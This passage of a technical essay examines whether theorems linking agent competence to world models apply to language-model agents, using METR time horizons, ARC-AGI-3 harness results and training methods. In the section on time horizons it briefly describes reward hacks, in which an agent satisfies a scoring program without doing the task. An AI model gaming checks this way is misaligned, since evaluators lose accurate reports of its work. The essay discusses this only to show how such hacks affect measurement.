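If an agent achieves a goal with probability s, and the best possible agent would achieve it with probability V\*, the agent's regret is 1 − s/V\*. Benchmarks report s. Usually nobody knows V\*, but it cannot be more than 1, so

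δ ≤ 1 − s.

An agent that completes a task 80% of the time has a regret of at most 0.2 on that task. Its regret could be much lower. For example, if the task depends on a server that is down one day in five, no agent can do better than 80%, so this agent's regret is zero.

Showing that regret is high requires a lower bound on V\*, which human results can provide. If a professional with the same tools completes a task 90% of the time and the agent completes it 45% of the time, the agent's regret is at least 0.5.

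Because the inequality holds for each task, it also holds on average, so an agent that scores 70% on a benchmark has an average regret of at most 0.3. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a limit on regret for every goal that its proof uses, and this agent might have no regret on 70% of the tasks and a regret of 1 on the rest.

An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The agents' average regret was therefore at most 0.21 on monitoring tasks and at most 0.75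 on writing that code, though the second bound is too loose to be very informative.

The larger difficulty is that success on a typical benchmark task may not reveal the probabilities in the agent's environment. Suppose a software project has a flaky test, which passes on 70% of runs although the code is correct, and the task is to get the test to pass. An agent can rerun the test until it passes, so its regret is zero whether the pass rate is 70% or 7%, and we can't infer the pass rate from its success.

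The goals in the proofs would force the agent to commit to a prediction. It might have to either create file A and then have at most 10 of the next 20 runs pass, or create file B and then have more than 10 pass. An agent that thought the test passed 7% of the time would choose A and succeed only 5% of the time. The benchmarks discussed here consist of tasks of the first kind, so an agent could score highly on them without meeting the theorem's condition, or fail many of them and still meet it.

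### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks that language-model agents can complete. Its suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each human completion time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

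In May 2026 METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

By the inequality above, the model's average regret is at most about 0.2 on three-hour tasks and 0.5 on tasks at its 50% horizon. Cifuentes's theorem for agents that randomize their choices requires a regret below 0.5 on every goal. An agent that passed every task exactly half the time could therefore have a regret of 0.5, at which the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the tasks were the goals the theorem requires.

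Real agents are less uniform than that. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. People have completed most of METR's tasks with the same instructions and tools, so many of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed were probably achievable, and its regret on those was high. Six failures on a task cannot show that its regret was 1, because an agent that succeeds 39% of the time would fail all six runs about one time in twenty.

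An agent's measured horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR looks for reward hacks, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore those runs. In the theorems' terms, the agent has achieved one goal, passing the scoring program, and failed at another, doing the task. If METR counted the run as a success, it would credit the agent with competence at the second goal. If it counts the run as a failure, it may overstate the agent's regret, because the agent might have been able to do the task without cheating.

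METR published a newer set of evaluations in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did better at coding than at tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

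This weakness matters less for the theorems than for forecasts about research. The theorems' goals are sequences of states and actions, so anyone who can see the environment can check whether the agent achieved them. "Design an evaluation that METR's staff find useful" is a goal of that type only if the environment's states include the staff's opinions. Agents are most competent at checkable tasks, which are the kind the theorems cover.

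### Why hours of work are not goal depth

Time horizon and goal depth, n, measure different things, so a 16-hour horizon does not necessarily mean a large n. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide the work among themselves. In the theorems, however, solving those problems one after another is a goal with a depth of at least 1,000.

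The goals in the proofs are repetitive. Pushing a shut door 2,500 times and having it open a specified number of times has a depth of about 5,000, although each push takes seconds and needs no skill. Someone might spend 16 hours debugging a program, but the formal goal, "eventually, all the tests pass", is a single sub-goal with a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues' bound is uninformative at that depth. The agent takes many steps to reach that goal, but it can choose steps it knows how to do, so its success doesn't limit its regret on goals that would require other steps.

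The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

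The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. If METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

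Some critics object to what people conclude from METR's chart. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: software scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He concludes that the horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing.

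These are good reasons to distrust forecasts about jobs or research, but some of the features Witkin complains about bring the tasks closer to the theorems' assumptions. The theorems assume that the agent has no deadline and can recover from any mistake. A benchmark that is lenient about resources and errors is closer to this than an office is, although METR still limits each run's time and tokens. However, any world model inferred from success on these tasks would be a model of METR's test environments, and Naam's comparison suggests that competence there carries over only partly to messier settings.

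### Agents that fail some goals completely

Uneven competence seems to be a serious problem for the original theorem, because its formula puts no limit on the error for a transition if the agent's regret is 1 on even one of the goals about that transition. Richens and colleagues ran an experiment partly to find out how much this matters in practice, using agents that planned with models learned from random walks.

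Their environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action could lead to at most five different states. The random walks had eleven different lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. Since there are 100 combinations of state and action, an agent with the shortest walk tried each about 5 times on average, and one with the longest about 100 times.

The researchers then used a simplified algorithm to extract a model from each agent's choices. Like Cifuentes's method, it gives the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, and finds the run lengths at which the agent's preference changes. The researchers compared the extracted model with the true transition probabilities. Some of the average errors were as follows.

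| Steps in the random walk | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every walk length and every depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals. The extraction still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle with a low average regret. The best agents' remaining error is about what one would expect from their experience. For comparison, estimating a 20% chance from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

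The example of the robot and the door shows how an agent with an accurate model can fail this badly. Suppose a push opens the door 30% of the time and the robot believes the figure is 35%. It has to choose between 100 openings in a row and 300 misses in a row. It chooses the openings because they are likelier under its belief. They are actually about 650,000 times less likely than the misses, so its regret is almost exactly 1.

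If the experimenter keeps the 300 misses and varies the number of openings from 1 to 300, the robot chooses wrongly only when that number is between 89 and 123. It switches its choice at 124 openings instead of the optimal 89, which gives an estimate of about 0.35. That estimate is off by 0.05, yet the robot fails almost completely at about a tenth of the goals. Deep goals of this kind magnify small errors in the agent's beliefs, so we should expect any imperfect agent to have very high regret on some of them.

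This is encouraging for applying the theorem to uneven systems, but the agents in the experiment failed only because their models were slightly wrong. Their planning was perfect. A language model may encode the right odds and still fail because it misreads the goal, loses count or refuses. Such failures would distort the estimates only a little if they were spread thinly over the bets, but if they affected every bet about one command, the estimate for that command would be worthless, and a low average error over all the commands could hide this.

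### Average regret and informative bets

Nayebi proved a theorem for agents whose regret is low on average but has no guaranteed limit on any single goal. The proof uses the same bets as the original proof, on whether N attempts will produce "at most k" or "more than k" successes, and it allows the agent to choose at random.

As in Nayebi's theorem on predicting messages, close bets reveal almost nothing, because picking the worse plan costs the agent so little. Call a bet informative if its better plan works with a probability of at least ½ + γ, for some margin γ between 0 and ½. On an informative bet, the chance that the agent picks the worse plan is at most its regret divided by

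c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

The uninformative bets are those with k close to the expected number of successes. There are relatively few of them when N is large. Their effect on the estimate is limited by a second constant,

t = √((1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)).

If the agent's average regret over all the bets is δ̄, the average error in the extracted probabilities is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c,

plus a small term that shrinks like 1/N.

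Suppose the average regret is 0.05, there are 100 attempts in each bet, and γ is 0.25. Then c is 2/3 and t is √3, or about 1.73. The first term is 0.173 and the second is 0.075, so the average error is at most about 0.25. Choosing γ to minimize this bound lowers it only to 0.24. More attempts per bet reduce only the first term, and with γ still at 0.25, lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 4,800 attempts per bet.

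A limit of 0.25 is weak, and the theorem's averaging makes it weaker. The average covers every combination of a state, an action and a next state, and in most environments the majority of these transitions never happen. In an environment of 20 states where each action has five equally likely outcomes, three-quarters of the transitions never happen. An agent that ignores its environment and signals "at most k" on every bet will be right about all of them. With 100 attempts per bet, its average regret is about 0.044, which is lower than the 0.05 in the example.

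The extraction procedure then returns a probability of zero for every transition. The average error is 0.05, well within the theorem's limit, yet the agent's choices contain no information about the environment. In a larger environment, the same agent would have an even lower average regret. The theorem holds, but a low average regret is evidence of a world model only if an agent that knew nothing about the environment would have done much worse.

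Choosing which transitions to test can make a low average regret informative. The procedure estimates each transition from its own bets, so the same reasoning should work for a selected set of transitions. If their probabilities average one half, an agent that always gives the same answer has an average regret close to 0.5, so an average regret of 0.05 would be impressive.

### Competence at only some actions

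Perhaps a language model understands some commands well and others badly. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), including Richens, proved that competence with a subset of actions implies a model of that subset. They define an affordance as an action that can be expected to have its intended result in a given state. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block, but not for one across the room.

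They define an agent's shortfall on a task as the difference between the best achievable chance of success and the agent's own chance, whereas regret elsewhere is a ratio. The agent is competent if its shortfall exceeds a limit ζ on at most a small share β of tasks of depth up to n. It may fail completely on those tasks.

For a deterministic agent of this kind, the policy determines a model of the afforded actions. The model has a characteristic error of

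φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))),

and the probability that the error for an afforded action exceeds φ by ε or more is at most

ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(β(1 − β)).

Suppose ζ is 0.2, n is 100, and the agent exceeds the limit on at most 5% of tasks. The characteristic error is then 0.06, and the probability of an error above 0.11 is at most 2.8%. The theorem therefore allows some complete failures, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and weakens quickly as failures become more common. If the agent may exceed the limit on up to 25% of tasks, the formula does not bound the chance of an error above 0.11, and at 50% it gives no guarantee for errors of any size.

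The difficulty for language models is an assumption Khetarpal and colleagues state before the theorem, that an agent's failure on one task is independent of its performance on the others. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5 commands out of 100 and fails every task that tests them. Its failure rate is 5%, so by the formula the chance of an error above 0.21 is less than one in 100,000. But the estimates for those 5 commands could be wrong by any amount.

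The published results suggest that language models' failures are clustered in this way. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work. The theorem is more useful if researchers apply it only to a group of commands that the agent handles reliably, though its conclusion will then cover only those commands. This would fit Li and colleagues' suspicion that general-purpose systems have only local world models.

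Khetarpal and colleagues used language models in a different role. A planner controlled a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks, and a language model predicted the result of each candidate move. With three blocks and a limit of four simulations, a planner that considered every move never found a rewarding arrangement. When the language model first listed the possible moves, the planner's average score rose to 3.75, and it finished the task in about five steps.

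The result doesn't test the theorem, because nobody extracted a model from an agent's choices. The improvement might mean that the language model predicts possible moves more accurately than impossible ones, or only that a search is easier with fewer moves to consider. The averages also come from only four runs of each method.

### What a suitable benchmark would contain

Current scores support the claim that some language-model agents have low average regret on some families of software tasks. It is reasonable to guess that an agent that completes most three-hour programming tasks can also predict what common commands do, but this is an ordinary inference from skill to knowledge. The theorem would support it only if researchers gave the agent the theorem's either-or goals.

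Software is a convenient first case because most commands always have the same effect in the same state. For a transition that always or never happens, Richens and colleagues' bound on the error is zero at any depth above 1, so a single choice between two plans is enough to recover it. Suppose the agent has to rename a file to a name that another file already uses. It must either create file A and then have the rename replace the existing file, or create file B and then have the existing file survive. One plan is certain to work and the other is certain to fail, so the agent's success rate is exactly 1 minus its regret, and a deterministic agent with any regret below 1 has to choose correctly.

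An agent that samples its answers has to choose correctly more than half the time. METR's usual six runs would be just enough to check this. If all six are correct, the true rate is above 61% with 95% confidence. If one of the six is incorrect, the true rate could be as low as 42%, and researchers would need more runs.

Commands with random effects, such as the flaky test, need the full series of bets with different values of k. Researchers should set the odds themselves, as in the simulated doors proposed earlier, so that they know the best achievable chance of success for each bet, since even an optimal agent loses some. With a test that passes 35% of the time and 100 runs per bet, an optimal agent would win about 96% of the time, averaged over all values of k. An agent that won 91% of the time would therefore have an average regret of around 0.05, rather than 0.09, its failure rate.

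The right answer should be "at most" in about half of the benchmark's bets and "more than" in the rest, so that an agent that always gives the same answer scores badly. Researchers should invent some of the commands, so that the agent can try them out beforehand but cannot have read about them. They would also have to use the same scaffold throughout, since a score measures the model and its scaffold together.

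No benchmark could cover every transition in a computer terminal, where the state includes the contents of every file. Researchers could instead randomly sample commands and states, and estimate the share on which the agent bets correctly. They should publish results for each command as well as the average, because an average would hide a command that the agent always gets wrong.

Separate results would also allow a check on the extracted model. Suppose the agent bet correctly on 40 of 50 commands. Researchers could then give it ordinary programming tasks, some of which needed the other 10. If it failed mainly on those tasks, the gaps in the extracted model would help explain its uneven competence. If it did equally well on both kinds of task, it would have to be managing without the predictions the bets tested, perhaps by trying a command and reading the result.

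## Where the model sits when an agent has tools and memory

An agent that tries a command and reads the result may be using its environment instead of predicting what the command will do. This is one of several ways a language-model agent can do well even if the language model itself contains little knowledge. The theorems do not distinguish between these ways, because the policy π(a|h, ψ) belongs to the whole system and everything between receiving the history and issuing the action counts as internal. The proofs do not show which part of the system supplied the transition probabilities that an observer extracts from its choices.

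### Places to keep a probability

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, separates the abilities inside the language model from the infrastructure that the scaffold provides and the code that the agent writes for itself. The argument about world models needs a slightly finer division. Suppose a system bets correctly on the stiff latch, which opens on 35% of pushes. The 35% could come from:

- the language model's weights, if its training covered this latch or many like it
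- the context, meaning the text the model is currently reading, if that includes a record of earlier pushes
- stored notes, if an earlier session saved "opens about one push in three" to a file that the scaffold loads
- a simulator that the agent can run, whether someone supplied it or the agent wrote it
- the environment, if the agent can look up the latch's specification before it bets.

All five are compatible with the same bets, but they differ in how the system will behave later. If the scaffold deletes the notes, a system that relied on them loses the latch's odds, while one that learned the odds in training keeps them.

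### Brooks's argument and the sandbox

Brooks called the world its own best model because it is always up to date and leaves out no detail. He is right for many goals. For example, the agent that reran a flaky test until it passed did not need to know the test's pass rate.

This strategy fails on the bets in the proofs, because an agent that got all its information from the latch would have none when it had to signal.

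An agent can recover the strategy if it has a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes don't count. Suppose the robot can push a replica of the door as often as it likes before it signals. After about 170 trial pushes, there is a 95% chance that its estimate is good enough to get every bet on 20 attempts right, except perhaps the two close ones at k = 6 and k = 7. The language model has to know how to run trials, count the openings and compare the result with k, but it needs no prior knowledge of this latch.

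So the system needs a model of the push's effect, but the language model within it does not. The replica takes a state and an action and returns a next state, so it serves as the system's predictor. If the replica's latch opened 70% of the time, the system would bet accordingly, and an observer would extract that figure instead of the real latch's probability.

A sandbox also helps less than it might seem to, because the agent must choose what to test and interpret the result. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Qian and colleagues that access to a perfect simulator did not by itself improve language-model agents' decisions. The agents often failed to run it when it would have helped, misused its output, or did worse when the researchers made them use it.

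In an argument similar to Brooks's, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Agent-Editing World Model* that predicting what a tool will return is difficult and adds little when a software agent can run the real tool. They trained a model to judge each proposed step as critical, exploratory or noisy, and to rewrite the noisy ones before the agent acts. Across six benchmarks, this raised the average scores of three agents by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative they tried. But to judge a step before the agent takes it, the model must still predict whether the step will help, which is a coarser prediction than what the tool will return.

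### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, shows how much the scaffold can matter. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells but isn't told the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for a level is the squared ratio of the human baseline's action count to the agent's, up to a cap, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Because consulting the world uses actions, and extra actions can lower the score, the benchmark is a poor fit for a purely Brooksian agent.

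ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 under two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The scores below are for games that ARC Prize has not made public.

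| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results under each harness, obtained at different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort.

The Adapter and Standard columns use the same weights, so the weights cannot explain the gap between them. The Adapter scores show that the weights are sufficient to infer the rules of unfamiliar games and plan with them, provided the system retains what the model has inferred. In the Standard setup, long-term memory holds only what the model chose to write down, so the scores also depend on how well the model takes notes, which is a different skill from inferring the rules.

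Extra reasoning effort more than triples the Standard score but barely changes the Adapter score. One explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules again. Consistent with this, when both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and compaction enabled. Comparisons between models are therefore meaningful only when the models use the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

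Neither of Astra's scores establishes the theorems' regret bound, because the games do not include the either-or bets. The Adapter result is still good evidence that the system predicts the effects of its moves. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by trial and error.

ARC Prize describes the notes Astra wrote as "compact symbolic world models". Some are only state representations, such as a line giving the player's position and the direction it faces. Others are closer to a predictor, such as a line recording which control rotates a piece and which lengthens it.

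### What an unnamed environment forces into memory

Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns one fixed environment, but an ARC-AGI-3 agent faces many games and has to discover which rules apply. Yamin, Deka and colleagues prove a theorem for this situation in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

Suppose a robot serves two buildings with identical-looking doors. One door opens with a push and the other with a pull. A sign in the lobby names the building, but the robot cannot see it from the door. Memory, in the theorem, is any function of the history on which the robot's choices depend. Let ε be the most by which the robot's expected reward falls short of the best achievable in either building, ρ the minimum chance that a near-optimal robot reaches the door, g the loss from making the wrong move there, γ the discount applied to later rewards, and t the step at which it arrives.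 For each building, define

η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g).

The robot's memory at the door then has one distribution in the first building and another in the second, and the total variation distance between them is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. If ε is 0.05, g is 0.5, the robot always reaches the door and discounting is negligible, then each η is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who read the robot's memory could then name the right building at least 90% of the time.

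Nayebi's memory theorem, which concerns predictions rather than actions, limits how far a low-regret agent can give two histories the same memory when they imply different answers to the tests it faces. For example, the caretaker locks the door on 3 days in 10. After a successful push, the door is certainly unlocked, and once it is shut again, the next push has a 70% chance of working. After two failed pushes, the chance is 12%. An agent with the same memory in both cases must bet the same way in both, so its average regret over the two bets is at least 0.29. An agent with a lower average must remember which case it is in.

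Both results apply to a scaffolded language model, but they may imply nothing about its weights. If the scaffold keeps the entire transcript in the context, the sign in the lobby is still in the context when the agent reaches the door, so the agent's memory distinguishes the buildings automatically. The theorems become informative when the system keeps less than the full history. Under the Standard harness, the model's notes must record every earlier discovery that changes the best move, and the model loses any rule it omits until it finds that rule again.

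A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues gives a condition under which an agent's memory contains a predictor. If the memory is sufficient to estimate the value of every action for a set of one-step test goals, some decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from it. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption, since an agent whose memory is sufficient to estimate all those values already has most of a predictor.

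One experiment tested small neural networks in a maze with one fork, where a hidden setting could swap the up and down controls. Agents without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, agents with memory 75% to 88%, and a memoryless agent that was told the setting 100%. When agents that had not been told the setting first arrived at the fork, a probe could not recover it from their internal states, because nothing in the corridor revealed it. On later visits, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem only after an agent has tried the controls, because agents that had not been told the setting could not meet the theorem's condition of choosing reliably on their first arrival.

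### Agents that write the model down

Some agents keep their predictor in code that people can read. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model used ten recorded trajectories to write a small program describing how a partly hidden environment behaves. A separate planner then chose actions by running the program. The system was competitive with standard methods that used 330 times as many online episodes. Although the predictor is in the code, the language model's weights still matter, because performance fell as the researchers withheld meaningful descriptions of the environment.

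The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* keeps a written list of a game's rules, but its results are harder to interpret. It won up to 54% of Minesweeper games, while a language model given the true rules won 26%. However, the researchers also trained the agent's weights by reinforcement learning, which they did not do for the comparison model. An agent without the list hardly improved, which is better evidence that the list helps.

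The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) writes a Python simulator of each ARC-AGI-3 game, checks it against past observations and plans with it. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared versions of the agent to find out which parts mattered. One version only had to keep a written description of the game, another also had to keep a working simulator, and the fullest also had to simplify its simulator regularly and confirm that it reproduced every recorded board exactly.

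| GPT-5.5's reasoning effort | Description only | With simulator | With simplified and checked simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| Extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% |

Requiring a simulator made the agent perform worse unless the agent also had to simplify and check the simulator. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version with only a description completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This does not show that the weights simulated the games, because that version could still write and run short scripts. Rodionov ran each condition only once per game, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so they may have been in its training data.

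In PRO-LONG, Fox and colleagues gave an agent a complete log of its observations but did not instruct it to model anything. In a game that requires moving two blocks through a maze, the agent wrote its own transition functions and used them to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% on all five attempts, while the same agent without the log averaged 34.2%.

### Tests that would locate the model

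Removing a component can be a misleading test when another component holds the same information. Fox and colleagues erased the agent's working files after every call to the model. The score hardly changed when the log was available (41.2% to 40.7%), but it dropped from 24.0% to 19.9% when it wasn't. Someone who had run only the first comparison might have concluded that the files held nothing useful. Researchers should remove components in combination and also test each one alone.

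Researchers could also give each component a different answer. They could set up a door for which each possible source implies different odds, then offer the system the bets on 20 pushes.

| Source | Chance that a push opens the door | k at which the system switches to "at most k" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, after training on a practice door | 20% | 4 |
| Stored notes | 35% | 7 |
| Simulator written in code | 50% | 10 |
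| Sandbox replica | 65% | 13 |
| The real door | 80% | 16 |

A system that switched at 7 would be relying on its notes. If it switched at a value between two of these, it might be combining sources, and the researchers could change one source at a time to see which ones affected its choices. They would have to keep the real door out of reach until the system had placed its bets, since a careful agent that noticed the conflict would check the door.

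Researchers could also replace the language model with a much weaker one. If the weaker model bet as well as the original with the same notes and code, those components would hold most of the system's information about the door. In ARC-AGI-3, researchers could stop Astra halfway through a game and restart it with only its notes, only its code or only its hidden reasoning. They could then have each version predict the next board for moves that Astra had not yet tried.

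## Base models and reinforcement-trained agents under the theorems

If a language model's weights contain a model of what actions do, it came from training. Developers usually train an agent first to predict text and later to succeed at tasks. These two kinds of training reward different things, so they call for different ways of looking for a world model.

### What each kind of training rewards

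A base model that trains on records of a robot at work has to predict both the robot's actions and the observations that follow, so, as Zhu points out, it can learn a policy and a world model together. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a push opens the door 70% of the time, the average loss on the result is 0.61 for a model that predicts 70%, 0.69 for one that predicts 50%, and 1.64 for one that predicts 10%. The true rate gives the lowest loss, so training moves the model's prediction towards it.

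This works only if the records suit the purpose. Zhu notes that when a record puts the result before the action, the same loss teaches the model to guess the action from the result. An example is "The door finally opened because I pulled." The records may also be selective. Suppose the latch is loose on half of all days, and a push opens the door 90% of the time when the latch is loose and 50% of the time when it is stiff. If the people who wrote the records could feel the latch and pushed only when it was loose, but never mentioned the latch, the records will show a 90% success rate. An agent that pushes whatever the state of the latch will succeed 70% of the time.

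Reinforcement learning penalises something else. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, write the usual loss as

L = −E[ Σₜ Aₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ],

where Aₜ, the advantage, measures how much better an attempt went than expected. Only the agent's actions appear inside the logarithm. If the robot pushes and reaches its goal, training makes "push" more likely in that situation. The model reads "The door opens" as context for its next action, but pays no penalty for having failed to expect it.

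### Which kind meets the theorems' premise

The necessity theorems assume competence across many goals, which training on text does not reward. A base model trained on records of a robot that pushed and pulled at random would learn to do the same. It might predict every latch perfectly and still choose at random in the either-or bets, so an observer could extract no world model from its choices.

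A base model's output already includes predictions of what happens next, so nobody needs to extract them. A researcher can give the model a record that ends with a push, read off the probability that it assigns to "The door opens", and test directly whether that probability is accurate. The theorems are useful when an observer can see only what an agent does.

Reinforcement training moves a model closer to the theorems' premise because it rewards success, often on thousands of different tasks. The model may still not meet the premise, since an agent can complete many tasks by trial and error. It can also still write predictions of observations, but it learned to do this in earlier training, and the new loss does not keep those predictions accurate. The odds implied by its choices may therefore be better evidence than the odds it writes down.

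### The theorem about myopic agents

Richens and colleagues also prove that a myopic agent, one that is good only at immediate results, reveals no bound on any transition probability, even if it is perfect (Theorem 2). This result might seem to exempt language models.

The proof starts from a table that lists, for each state and each set of acceptable next states, the action most likely to lead into that set. The table is enough to build an optimal myopic agent, so an observer can't learn more from the agent than from the table. Richens and colleagues use an environment where every action has the same effects. Any table is optimal there whatever the transition probabilities are, so the table gives no information about them.

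The paper concludes that no procedure can "even partially determine the transition probabilities" from the agent's policy. That is true of each probability taken alone, but the policy does limit how the probabilities compare. If an optimal agent pushes when it wants the door open, pushing must open the door at least as often as pulling does. The agent's choice when it wants the door shut reveals the action least likely to open it. An observer can therefore rank three actions, allowing for ties, but with more than three may be unable to order those in the middle.

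So a perfect myopic agent has to know which actions are best for which immediate results. This is less than a world model, because the same ranking of actions is compatible with almost any odds of success. Suppose a push opens a door 70% of the time and a pull never does. A second door ignores the robot's action 99% of the time, and in those cases it opens 20% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it behaves like the first door. A push opens the second door 20.5% of the time and a pull 19.8%, so the ranking is the same. The theorem's conclusion therefore does not depend on the special case in which all actions are equivalent.

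A ranking gives actual odds only if the observer already knows some of them. If the robot also had a lever known to open the door half the time, its preference for pushing the door over using the lever would show that a push works at least half the time. Nayebi's lottery tickets serve the same purpose as the lever. Richens and colleagues' main theorem needs no known odds because the agent has to compare different numbers of successes for the same action, which requires goals with more than one step.

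### Why a next-token predictor is not exempt

Theorem 2 shows that myopic agents need no world model. It classifies agents by the goals they can achieve, not by how they are trained, so a critic can't conclude that a language model is myopic just because it learns to predict only the next token.

Suppose developers train a model only to predict the next token in records of an optimal robot answering the either-or bets about the latch. If the model learns to copy the robot's first moves exactly, it is optimal on those bets, and the main theorem applies to it in full. By the chain rule, a model that gives each next token the correct probability also gives whole sequences the correct probabilities, so training one step at a time can produce competence over many steps. Rewarding an agent only at the end of a long task does not ensure that it can do long tasks.

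The argument would fail even if the model were myopic. Theorem 2 shows only that a myopic agent's choices need not reveal a world model, so the agent could still have one. The theorem also concerns an observer who sees only the agent's chosen action, whereas a next-token predictor trained on records gives a probability for every possible result of a push.

### Training one model to act and to predict

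Several projects in 2026 restored the penalty for mispredicting observations during reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues' method, PaW, trains the same network on its rewards and on predicting the observation that followed each action in its practice records. This added about 2% to training time, and the finished agent still acts without writing predictions first.

The method was tested on household tasks in ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The tests measured success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

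| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With true observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With observations shuffled between actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With true observations and the ordinary text loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

The shuffled and random versions gained little, which is good evidence that the improvement came from learning which action leads to which result. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 3 points in ALFWorld and 4 in WebShop. The largest gain was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which succeeded in WebShop 4% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 62% of the time with PaW. Without PaW, it had almost nothing to learn from because it almost never earned a reward, but every action still produced an observation.

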